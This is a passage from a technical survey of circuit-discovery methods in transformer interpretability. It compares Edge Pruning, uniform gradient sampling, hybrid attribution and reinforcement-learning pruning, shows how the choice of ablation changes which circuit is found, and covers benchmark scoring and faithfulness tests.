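Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, and only Edge Pruning did better than that. Its running time barely changes with the number of prompts because it takes 3,000 training steps either way. The methods were much closer on simpler tasks, including IOI with a single template, where individual scores may be good enough.

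Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs. This is a stricter test than comparing its output with a circuit that researchers identified by hand, because the correct circuit is known for certain. However, both programs are far simpler than what a language model does.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson also learn coefficients for edges, but with their own sampling scheme, uniform gradient sampling (UGS):

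1. Give each edge an adjustable number $\tilde{\theta}$ and convert it to a keep-probability $\theta = \sigma(\tilde{\theta})$. Every edge starts with $\tilde{\theta} = 1$, or a probability of about 0.73.
2. For each run, draw the edge's coefficient. With probability $w = \theta(1-\theta)$, draw it uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise, set it to 1 with overall probability $\theta - w/2$, or to 0 with overall probability $1 - \theta - w/2$.
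3. Ablate any edge that touches a component with no remaining route from the input or to the output.
4. Run the model with these coefficients and compute the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to each one.
5. For each edge, average the gradient over the runs in which its coefficient came from the uniform draw. Add the gradient of the penalty and update $\tilde{\theta}$.
6. Repeat with new prompts, then keep the edges whose parameters finish above a threshold.

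The draws become more decisive as the search becomes more certain about an edge:

| Keep-probability θ | Uniform draw | Set to 0 | Set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.055 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.985 |

The uniform draws let UGS estimate the effect of fully ablating an edge. The average slope from 0 to 1 equals the difference between keeping the edge and ablating it, as with the averaged gradients behind EAP-IG. But UGS samples the other edges at the same time, so the estimate reflects how much the edge matters in the circuits sampled during the search.

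To save computation, UGS estimates this for many edges in the same run. This makes the estimates approximate, because one edge's partial coefficient can affect another edge's gradient. UGS limits this interference by making uniform draws rarer as θ approaches 0 or 1.

The small network that gave ACDC trouble, whose output is the larger of $3A$ and $2B$, shows why it helps to sample the other edges. The loss is again the squared difference from 3. This example considers only the edges from A and B to the output, each with a keep-probability that starts at 0.5 and a penalty of 2 for being kept. Ablating A adds 1 to the loss when B is present and 9 when it isn't, an average of 5. Ablating B adds 0 when A is present and 8 when it isn't, an average of 4. Both averages exceed the penalty, so both probabilities rise, but A's rises faster. Once A's probability passes 0.75, B's average falls below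 2 and B's probability starts to fall.

The order of testing no longer matters, but the starting point can. If the search began with the probability of keeping B near 1 and the probability of keeping A near 0, it would stay there, because adding A would take only 1 off the loss and add 2 to it.

On IOI with counterfactual ablation, UGS found a circuit of 385 edges, or 1.2% of the total, with a KL divergence of 0.220. This was 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence, and the divergence was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of about the same size. On both IOI and Greater-Than, UGS had the lowest loss at every circuit size under all four kinds of ablation that Li and Janson tried. One of the other methods they compared, HardConcrete sampling on edges, left many edges undecided even after 10,000 batches, while UGS left only a handful undecided.

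These figures for UGS aren't comparable with the published results for Edge Pruning, because the two studies used different prompts and counterfactuals.

### Fitting optimal constants with the circuit

In optimal ablation, the least damaging constant for a component depends on what else is ablated, so a constant fitted with one head ablated may work badly with a thousand edges ablated. ACDC would therefore have to refit the constants every time it tested an edge, requiring tens of thousands of fits for GPT-2 small. EAP computes its scores around the intact model, before there is a circuit to fit the constants to.

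Methods that learn coefficients don't have this problem, because they already run gradient descent. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the coefficients and the constants, so the two can improve together. Li and Janson update a constant only through edges whose coefficient is exactly 0. On other edges, the constant is mixed with the component's real value, so it would adapt to mixtures that the final circuit never uses.

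Li and Janson fit one constant for each component and send it along all of that component's ablated edges. A separate constant for each edge would still count as total ablation, but in GPT-2 small it would raise the number of fitted values from about 19,000, including those for the embedding, to about 4.1 million. They argue that the extra freedom might also increase what the model can compute, because each later component could receive a value tailored to it. Using one constant per component also makes ablating all of a component's outgoing edges the same as ablating the component itself.

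When they compared search algorithms, they discarded the constants from the search and fitted new ones for every circuit, including those found by ACDC and EAP, so UGS didn't gain an advantage from having trained its constants for longer.

### Cost and sensitivity to the penalty

Li and Janson generally used batches of 60 runs, so 10,000 batches take 600,000 forward and backward passes, far more than EAP needs. But the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of edges, so the approach can extend to models too large for ACDC. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on a task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Each search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

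When the prompt gave only an instruction, the circuit had 1,041 edges and an accuracy of 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, the circuit had 1,464 edges and an accuracy of 87%, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Both are very small for a model of that size, but Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region and regard the rest as an open problem.

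The penalty also takes some tuning. Edge Pruning runs usually finish slightly short of their target, so the researchers set targets above 100%, which no circuit can reach. For one Tracr program, they found it easy to penalise edges too little or too much, and needed 6,000 steps to get a reliable result even though the model had only three layers.

Researchers also have not agreed on what the penalty should count. A circuit with 400 edges among 20 components may be easier or harder to understand than one with 400 edges among 100. Li and Janson penalise an edge more when few of the other edges connected to its components are likely to stay, which favours circuits with fewer components. They do this because researchers may eventually want to combine the circuits for many tasks, and the circuits would interact less if each used fewer components. Someone interested in a single circuit might reasonably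 choose a different penalty.

### Combining pruning with attribution scores

EAP can narrow the search before Edge Pruning, as it can before ACDC. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) runs EAP with a low threshold, then starts Edge Pruning from the scores of the remaining edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 94% of the edges removed, this took 1,579 seconds and gave a KL divergence of 0.188, compared with 2,921 seconds and 0.190 for Edge Pruning alone.

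The hybrid kept all four S-inhibition heads, some of which EAP misses when used alone to find a small circuit. This fits the idea that EAP's scores are good enough to remove clearly irrelevant edges but not to make the final selection. But an edge that the filter removes can't be restored, and a name mover with a flat gradient might score low enough to be removed. Gu and colleagues tested one task in one model and had not tuned the threshold, so it is unclear how often this would happen elsewhere.

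All these methods start again for every task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, instead trained a single agent by reinforcement learning to prune circuits for many tasks. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small. At each step, the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a large penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness here is

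$$f = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{circuit})}{D_{\text{KL}}(\text{no edges})} ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an empty circuit.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve tasks, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and completing Python documentation. With no further training, it found circuits for seven new tasks with faithfulness of at least 0.82. After brief extra training on each new task, it found smaller circuits than an agent trained from scratch for more than twice as long. Its circuits also matched or beat the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges on nine of the ten tasks compared, so the agent had learned to do more than follow the scores.

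But ACDC found smaller circuits than the agent on nine of ten tasks. For IOI, ACDC reached a faithfulness of 0.90 with 211 edges, while the agent reached 0.96 with 1,123. The agent used about 2,500 forward passes, compared with 11,900 for ACDC, but training it had taken about 600,000, and the extra training for a new task took about 40,000 more. Khadka doesn't claim that the agent reduces total compute, and presents the result as evidence that a pruning procedure can transfer between tasks. The comparison didn't include Edge Pruning or UGS, which are more relevant alternatives for anyone willing to use compute on training.

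### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

A better search can't simplify a model's computation, so in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed how the model is trained. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

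They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string. To find each circuit, they learned which nodes to keep. A node here is much smaller than a head: it can be one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one channel that a layer reads from or writes to in the residual stream. The procedure is as follows:

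1. Give each node a parameter between −1 and 1. Keep the node if the parameter is positive and ablate it otherwise.
2. Ablate a node by fixing it at its average over the training data, not just over the task's prompts.
3. Minimise the loss on the correct answers plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. The keep-or-ablate step has no useful gradient, so use the slope of a smooth curve in its place during the backward pass.
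4. After training, search for the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, and rescale the final logits to correct the circuit's confidence.

The results depended heavily on the settings, including the size of the penalty, so the researchers tuned the procedure with 256 runs for each combination of model and task.

At the same task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from dense models that predicted the training data equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the type to the end of the string. An edge in these circuits is one nonzero weight, while each of the 385 edges that UGS found in GPT-2 small carries a whole vector between components,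 so the two counts aren't comparable.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reported that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapping the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to close a string with the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. These early results suggest that the models share some signals, but don't establish that they share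 a circuit.

### Circuits the full model doesn't use

A learned circuit can match the full model's output and still work differently. Suppose a model normally computes an answer through a route of three edges, and has a backup route of one edge that takes over only when the first is ablated. Either route alone gives the right output, so both have a loss of zero. But the penalty on edges is $3\lambda$ for the normal route and only $\lambda$ for the backup, so the search would return the backup.

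Every method that judges circuits by their output can make this mistake. The risk may be greater here, because gradient descent explores combinations of edges that a person or a greedy search would never try, and the penalty favours any shortcut it finds. Gao and colleagues add another risk by minimising the loss on correct answers, which can reward a circuit for outperforming the model.

Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation. As a partial check, they ablated each edge of a circuit both in the circuit and in the full model. Every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges did some damage to the circuit but made no difference to the full model. The full model may be able to compensate for losing these edges, or they may matter in the circuit only because the search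 removed the alternatives. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise confirming any conclusion about a circuit in the full model.

Gao and colleagues did this for a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. In their account, one attention head estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The unpruned model and dense models of similar ability made exactly this error. This is much stronger evidence than a low loss, because the circuit correctly implied a failure on inputs that the search had never used. But each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret, and they interpreted only three, chosen because they looked simple.

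## How the choice of ablation changes the circuit found

Every search method requires researchers to choose a replacement value for the edges it leaves out, and different values can lead to different circuits. In a trained language model, nobody can be certain which circuit is right, so Miller and colleagues compared replacement values in small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from known programs.

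### An edge that carries only position

One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string "xax", the outputs are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the MLP block in the first layer and the head in the second. The MLP block marks each "x", and the head averages the marks.

The head also has an edge directly from the input. This edge carries both the character and its position, but the head uses only the position, which determines the characters it includes in the average. Zero ablation removes the position, so the head can't select the earlier characters, and the edge has to stay in the circuit. Counterfactual ablation might instead insert the value from another string, such as "bxa". This changes the characters but preserves the third position, so the head still selects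 the earlier characters and the edge can be removed from the circuit.

This edge had distorted an earlier comparison of search algorithms. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and a method that ranks components by gradients. All three used or approximated counterfactual ablation, but the reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation. The algorithms therefore got lower scores for dropping an edge that makes no difference under the ablation they used.

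Miller and colleagues ran all three algorithms again, after adapting the second and third to work on edges. The algorithms still did not fully recover the zero-ablation reference. When the reference contained the edges needed under counterfactual ablation, all three recovered it perfectly, both in this model and in a second compiled model that reverses its input. A poor match with a reference circuit can therefore come from a difference in ablations rather than a flaw in the algorithm. Researchers can find such a mismatch in a compiled model by reading its program, but they can't do this for the hand-made circuits in GPT-2 small, which has no program to read.

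Two ablations can even select circuits with no edges in common. Suppose a model's output is $A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ come from separate edges. $A$ is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and $B$ is always 5. The circuit may keep only one edge, and the loss is the mean squared difference from the full output. Zero ablation selects $B$, because setting $B$ to zero gives a loss of 25, while setting $A$ to zero gives a loss of 1. Mean ablation selects $A$, because replacing $B$ with its mean leaves the output unchanged, while replacing $A$ with its mean still gives a loss of 1.

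| | Loss if only A's edge stays | Loss if only B's edge stays |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 25 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation selects $B$ because setting it to zero moves the output far from 5. Replacing $B$ with its mean leaves the output unchanged, so mean ablation selects $A$, the only part that differs between prompts. Both choices are correct, but $B$ explains why the output is near 5 and $A$ explains why it is 4 on some prompts and 6 on others.

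### Circuits for GPT-2 small under four ablations

Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with uniform gradient sampling (UGS), using optimal, counterfactual, mean and resample ablation in turn. Among circuits with 1,000 edges, the lowest loss under optimal ablation was 32% below the lowest under counterfactual ablation, 62% below that under mean ablation and 88% below that under resample ablation. The gaps were larger for smaller circuits. On Greater-Than, the task of completing a year, optimal ablation again gave by far the lowest losses.

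No total ablation does less damage than the optimal constant, and the proof also works for a whole set of ablated components, provided the constants are fitted well. The direction of the result for mean and resample ablation is therefore guaranteed, and only the sizes of the two gaps are informative. The gap with counterfactual ablation is not guaranteed. As with single components, counterfactual ablation removes less information but does more damage, and Li and Janson again attribute the difference to spoofing.

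That explanation is plausible for IOI. The counterfactual prompts contain other names, so the ablated edges pass later components information about people who don't appear in the sentence. A general push towards names is a less likely explanation, because the counterfactual prompts also call for a name and so produce much the same push. Still, the fitted constants could adjust the strength of that push more precisely.

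A lower loss at each size also means that researchers need fewer edges to reach a given loss. Under mean or resample ablation, some of the extra edges may be in the circuit only because their replacement values would disrupt the model. Such edges would reflect the choice of ablation rather than how the model performs the task.

### Judging the hand-found circuits

Li and Janson also compared the circuits that researchers had found by hand with the best circuits from their own search. The circuits from the search had lower loss, and the table shows by how much.

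| Ablation | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 29% | 42% |
| Counterfactual, mean and resample | 84–85% | 70–84% |

Under optimal ablation, the searched circuits have the same number of edges as the hand-found ones. Under the other three ablation methods, they have fewer edges and still have much lower loss. On IOI, the hand-found circuit's loss is about 1.4 times the best possible under optimal ablation, but more than 6 times the loss of a smaller circuit under the other methods.

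Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. People built these circuits by working out what each part does, so the circuits arguably contain the parts that matter. If an ablation makes these circuits look far worse than a smaller circuit, the extra loss may come from the replacement values.

The weak point is the assumption that the hand-found circuits are nearly right. For IOI, the list of edges is Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, with many untested connections, so a search could improve on it. Using a circuit to choose the ablation and then using that ablation to judge circuits is also somewhat circular.

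Another possibility is that optimal ablation makes poor circuits look good, because Li and Janson fit new constants for each circuit. Their test on random circuits suggests that it doesn't make every circuit look good, since those circuits still had about 15 times the loss of a good one.

A rough comparison of published figures suggests that switching from mean to optimal ablation reduces loss by a much larger percentage for the hand-found IOI circuit than for random circuits. If the hand-found circuit has about 1,000 edges, as in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch reduces its loss by about 90%, compared with only 40% for random circuits.

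This fits the claim that mean ablation was feeding misleading values to heads that belong in the circuit. But the constants could also be compensating for parts of the model that Wang and colleagues left out. They wanted to explain how the model chooses between two names, so they had little reason to include parts that only make a name likely. KL divergence penalises the absence of those parts, and a fitted constant can make up for it. The comparison is good evidence that the other ablations exaggerate the faults of the hand-found circuit, but weaker evidence that optimal ablation is the right way to evaluate circuits in general.

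### How MIB scores a method

These comparisons use different prompts and measures in different studies. Mueller and colleagues built the MIB benchmark to hold both fixed. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it can do.

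MIB ablates everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values. With $F$ for the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ for the model with every component ablated, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)} .$$

A method supplies circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges. The benchmark summarises them in two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

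The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when the circuits stay close to the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and join the points with straight lines.

Suppose one method's faithfulness rises steadily to 1 when the circuit includes a tenth of the edges, then stays there. Another method's faithfulness rises to 2 by the same point, stays there until the circuit includes half of the edges, then falls steadily to 1.

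| | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 and stays | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Overshoots to 2 | 1.65 | 0.70 |

The second method does much better on CPR but much worse on CMD. Its circuits might help someone find the parts of the model that promote the right answer, but they leave out the parts that work against it. Mueller and colleagues therefore select the edges with the highest scores when measuring CPR, and those with the highest absolute scores when measuring CMD, so that the CMD circuits include edges that work against the answer.

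Neither score is very informative about the small circuits that people hope to understand, such as UGS's IOI circuit, which has only 1.2% of the edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that circuits with 1–2% of the components get the same weight as circuits with 50–51%, where nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour. If a method's circuits recovered nothing below 2%, that range would add only 0.02 to its CMD.

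The version of EAP-IG that blends the two prompts had the best average scores on both CMD and CPR. UGS, run with counterfactual ablation, was competitive on CMD but not on CPR, as expected for a method designed to match the model. It also needed too much memory for the larger models. Methods that select whole components did poorly, because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges.

Ablating each edge directly, instead of estimating the effect, gave the best scores on IOI in GPT-2 small. On the same task in Qwen, it had a CMD of 0.49, much worse than the 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor result in Qwen. The method also scores edges separately, so it can miss their joint effects.

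### Three replacement values in the same benchmark

Mueller and colleagues also ran edge attribution patching (EAP) with three different replacement values, and scored the results with counterfactual ablation each time. The last row is for a model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, and shows how well EAP's scores separate the circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

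| Test | Mean | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI: CMD | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen, IOI: CMD | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, multiple choice: CMD | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI: CPR | 0.29 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, IOI: CPR | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, multiple choice: CPR | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Known circuit: separation of edges | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

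Counterfactual values gave the best result in five of the six tests on ordinary models, as expected when the search and the scoring use the same ablation. The exception was the CPR for IOI in Qwen, where they did no better than random scores.

In the last row, the only one scored without an ablation, counterfactual values perform worst. This suggests that much of their lead elsewhere comes from the scoring. The differences are small and the row covers only one model, so it doesn't show that mean or optimal values are better at finding the true circuit.

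These results also provide little evidence about optimal ablation as Li and Janson use it. Mueller and colleagues fitted each constant separately before the search, so the constants were not adapted to the circuit. They then used counterfactual values instead of these constants for scoring.

A second team found the same kind of mismatch with a different method. In *IPE*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) score whole paths from the input to the output, either by removing a path's contribution or by replacing it with what a counterfactual prompt would have produced. On IOI in GPT-2 small, switching from removal to replacement raised CPR from 0.72 to 2.24 and lowered CMD from 0.28 to 0.02. They had expected replacement to do better because the benchmark itself uses counterfactuals. In Qwen, both versions scored about equally badly, perhaps because the search found too few edges.

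### Later results on the benchmark

Researchers have since improved on these scores, mostly by combining or refining existing methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and from Edge Pruning, which they initialized with EAP-IG's scores. This gave the highest CPR on all three tests they entered, including 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

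Nikankin and colleagues got especially strong CMD scores by changing how they selected edges. They recomputed EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also fixed the proportion of edges with positive scores and chose the final set by integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, instead of greedily. However, their method did worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

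In 2026, Zhang and Wang tested their second-order correction to attribution patching on six combinations of model and task from MIB. With five steps, the correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD in five of the six. The exception was IOI in Gemma.

The most recent comparison is between two methods that learn their rankings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues draw sets of attention heads, replace each set with counterfactual values, and learn which replacements do the most damage. On MIB's public test prompts, a single untuned run of their method had a better CMD than the published circuits of the other method, Matryoshka Attribution. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits considerably overshoot the full model, which raises their CPR. The choice of score can therefore change which method looks better, even when the ablation is fixed.

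All these entries competed under counterfactual ablation. They show that the search can be improved for that test, but not which ablation to use.

### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took the opposite approach to MIB and varied the choices on purpose. The study covers IOI in GPT-2 small and uses the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. Mahale crossed seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

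- how the search scores edges;
- the ablation;
- the counterfactual prompts, for the ablations that need them;
- the measure of performance;
- the threshold for accepting a circuit;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random seed, which selects the prompts.

He registered the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring options crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the results cover only the other 7,561.

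The median pair of circuits shared 4% of the edges that appeared in either one. Much of this low overlap is due to differences in circuit size. About a third of the circuits have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. Based on Mahale's counts of circuits at each size, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not overlap by more than 4%, whichever edges they contained.

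The main thing to explain is therefore the circuit's size, which depends heavily on the ablation. Mahale attributes 78.8% of the variation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the interaction between the ablation and the counterfactual prompts, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the other. The ablation alone accounts for 4.4%.

Mahale also turned each circuit into a brief statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. Each statement describes which part of the model contains most of the circuit and how widely the circuit is spread. The most common statement was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many components, followed by the statement that it is in the late layers and in only a few components. The next table shows how often two analyses led to different statements.

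| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Counterfactual prompts | 70.9% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Fixing the ablation barely helps, even though it is involved in most of the variation in size. This may be because the effect of an ablation depends on the counterfactual prompts, so changing the prompts can still change the circuit. The figures also come from fixing only one choice at a time. One remedy would be to fix the ablation and the counterfactual prompts together, as MIB does.

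The circuits look different but may do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for this in circuits found from different inputs. Mahale counters that his circuits hardly agree, beyond chance, about which prompts they get right. However, the smallest circuits choose the right name only about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms for the task.

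Mahale acknowledges other limits. The study has one author and covers one model and one task, and a planned replication on Pythia-160m had not been run by August 2026. The threshold rejected some measures much more often than others, so about half of the surviving results come from a single measure. The study omits optimal ablation because the library doesn't include it. At a fixed size, the statements were also more consistent than those from random circuits, so the searches were finding something real.

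### Whether one ablation is canonical

Li and Janson call optimal ablation canonical, in a certain sense, because it is the unique answer to their question of how well the model could do without a component. Miller and colleagues argue that "the ablation partly determines the task" and that a set of prompts doesn't have a best circuit until someone also chooses an ablation and a measure.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Li and Janson start from a fixed question, while Miller and colleagues point out that researchers have different questions. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that chooses the right name.

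| Question | Ablation that fits it |
|---|---|
| Which parts produce the whole behaviour, including what is the same on every prompt? | zero |
| Which parts carry information that varies across the task's prompts? | optimal, or mean as a cheaper substitute |
| Which parts carry one particular distinction, such as which name occurs twice? | counterfactual |

Some ablations may still be better than others. Li and Janson's argument is strongest as a comparison of mean, resample and optimal ablation, which all address the second question.

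The case against zero and counterfactual ablation is weaker. A fitted constant can supply the model's general tendency to predict names, so it can hide the parts that someone asking the first question wants to find. Zero ablation exposes those parts, but it may keep some edges only because zeroing them would disrupt the model. Adding prompts where no name should follow would avoid both problems. To answer the third question, researchers need pairs of prompts that differ only in the distinction they care about.

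Optimal ablation still leaves choices open. The replacement value is only one of the six choices that Miller and colleagues list, and a constant can take more than one form. In X-Proportion, a separate constant at each position could supply all the positional information the head needs, so the edge from the input would drop out of the circuit, whereas it would stay with a single constant for all positions. Li and Janson use a single constant in their circuit search, but taken strictly, their argument favours a separate one for each position, because it also carries no information about the prompt and never does worse. The circuit found with separate constants would explain how the model counts the "x"s, but not how the head identifies which characters came before.

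## Testing whether a circuit is faithful

The choices that shape a search for circuits also affect the finished circuit's faithfulness score. Researchers usually give this score as a single number, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI. Small changes to the test can change that number a great deal.

### Two ways to isolate a circuit

Researchers can isolate a circuit by running the model on a clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit, as Wang and colleagues did, or by running it on a counterfactual prompt and restoring the circuit's components to their values from the clean prompt.

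Suppose a model passes a name from the input to component A, from A to component B, and from B to the output. The two tests treat incomplete circuits very differently:

| Proposed circuit | Clean prompt, rest ablated | Counterfactual prompt, circuit restored |
|---|---|---|
| A only | fails | passes |
| B only | fails | passes |
| A and B | passes | passes |

If researchers restore only A, B receives A's clean value and computes its own clean value as usual. The test therefore shows that A carries enough information for the rest of the model to finish the task, but not that the proposed circuit includes the parts that finish it. Ablating everything outside the circuit on a clean prompt reveals that B is missing from the circuit, because B then has its counterfactual value.

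With counterfactual values, both tests miss components that do the same thing on both prompts. Neither test shows whether the rest of the model could do the task without the circuit. To find that out, researchers have to ablate the circuit itself.

### Retesting the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by ablating heads. This left every connection between two circuit heads intact, including some that the circuit doesn't contain, such as those from the previous-token heads straight to the name movers. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating connections (edges) instead of heads, and varied several other details.

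| Change to the test | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | much higher |
| Insert values from single counterfactual prompts instead of means | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | lower |
| Use BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | higher |
| Average the replacement values over more prompts | higher |
| Average the shares instead of dividing the averages | much higher |

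The version with edges at specific token positions, which is closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, had a median score well over 100%. The drop from using single counterfactual prompts was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues ablated heads, but not when they ablated edges.

The size of the averaging set probably matters because a mean over a few prompts still contains information about the particular names in them, which can distort the output of later heads. That information fades as the set grows. A single counterfactual prompt is an averaging set of one, so its lower score fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.

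A stronger example of misleading values comes from a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activations with their means, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With counterfactual values, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because every counterfactual prompt named an athlete from a different sport. The researchers who found the circuit only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so this result doesn't contradict their claim.

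### Ratios, averages and spread

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Another method is to calculate the share recovered on each prompt and average the shares. Two invented prompts show how much the results can differ. The full model has a logit difference of 5 on one prompt and 1 on the other.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
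|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Circuit A | 3 (60%) | 3 (300%) | 100% | 180% |
| Circuit B | 1 (20%) | 1.8 (180%) | 47% | 100% |

Each circuit gets a perfect score on one of the measures, yet neither matches the model on either prompt.

The measures differ because they weight the prompts differently. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Then

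$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j} \cdot \frac{c_i}{m_i} ,$$

so the ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model has a clear preference. For circuit A, this is $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 60\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 300\% = 100\%$. The average of ratios gives every prompt the same weight, which makes it very sensitive to prompts where the full model is nearly undecided. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, that prompt alone scores 30,000%.

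Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size for the IOI circuit. Even without them, the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 87% is a poor guide to what the circuit does on any one prompt. Averaging the absolute gap $|m_i - c_i|$ would prevent errors in opposite directions from cancelling. For circuits A and B, the average gaps are 2 and 2.4, which are large compared with the model's own average of 3.

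### Keeping components or keeping edges

Testing a set of edges by keeping whole components can also hide missing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges. If a circuit includes one of them, a test that keeps the whole head also keeps the other 408.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token that followed a repeated sequence, and ACDC found circuits for this task under five input conditions. The paper then compared two tests of the edges that appeared under all five conditions. One test kept only those edges, and the other kept every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one of them.

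In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all the outgoing edges raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. The looser test can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit, such as the core, look almost perfect. The complete circuits that ACDC found already had an accuracy of 88% in the largest model with only their own edges.

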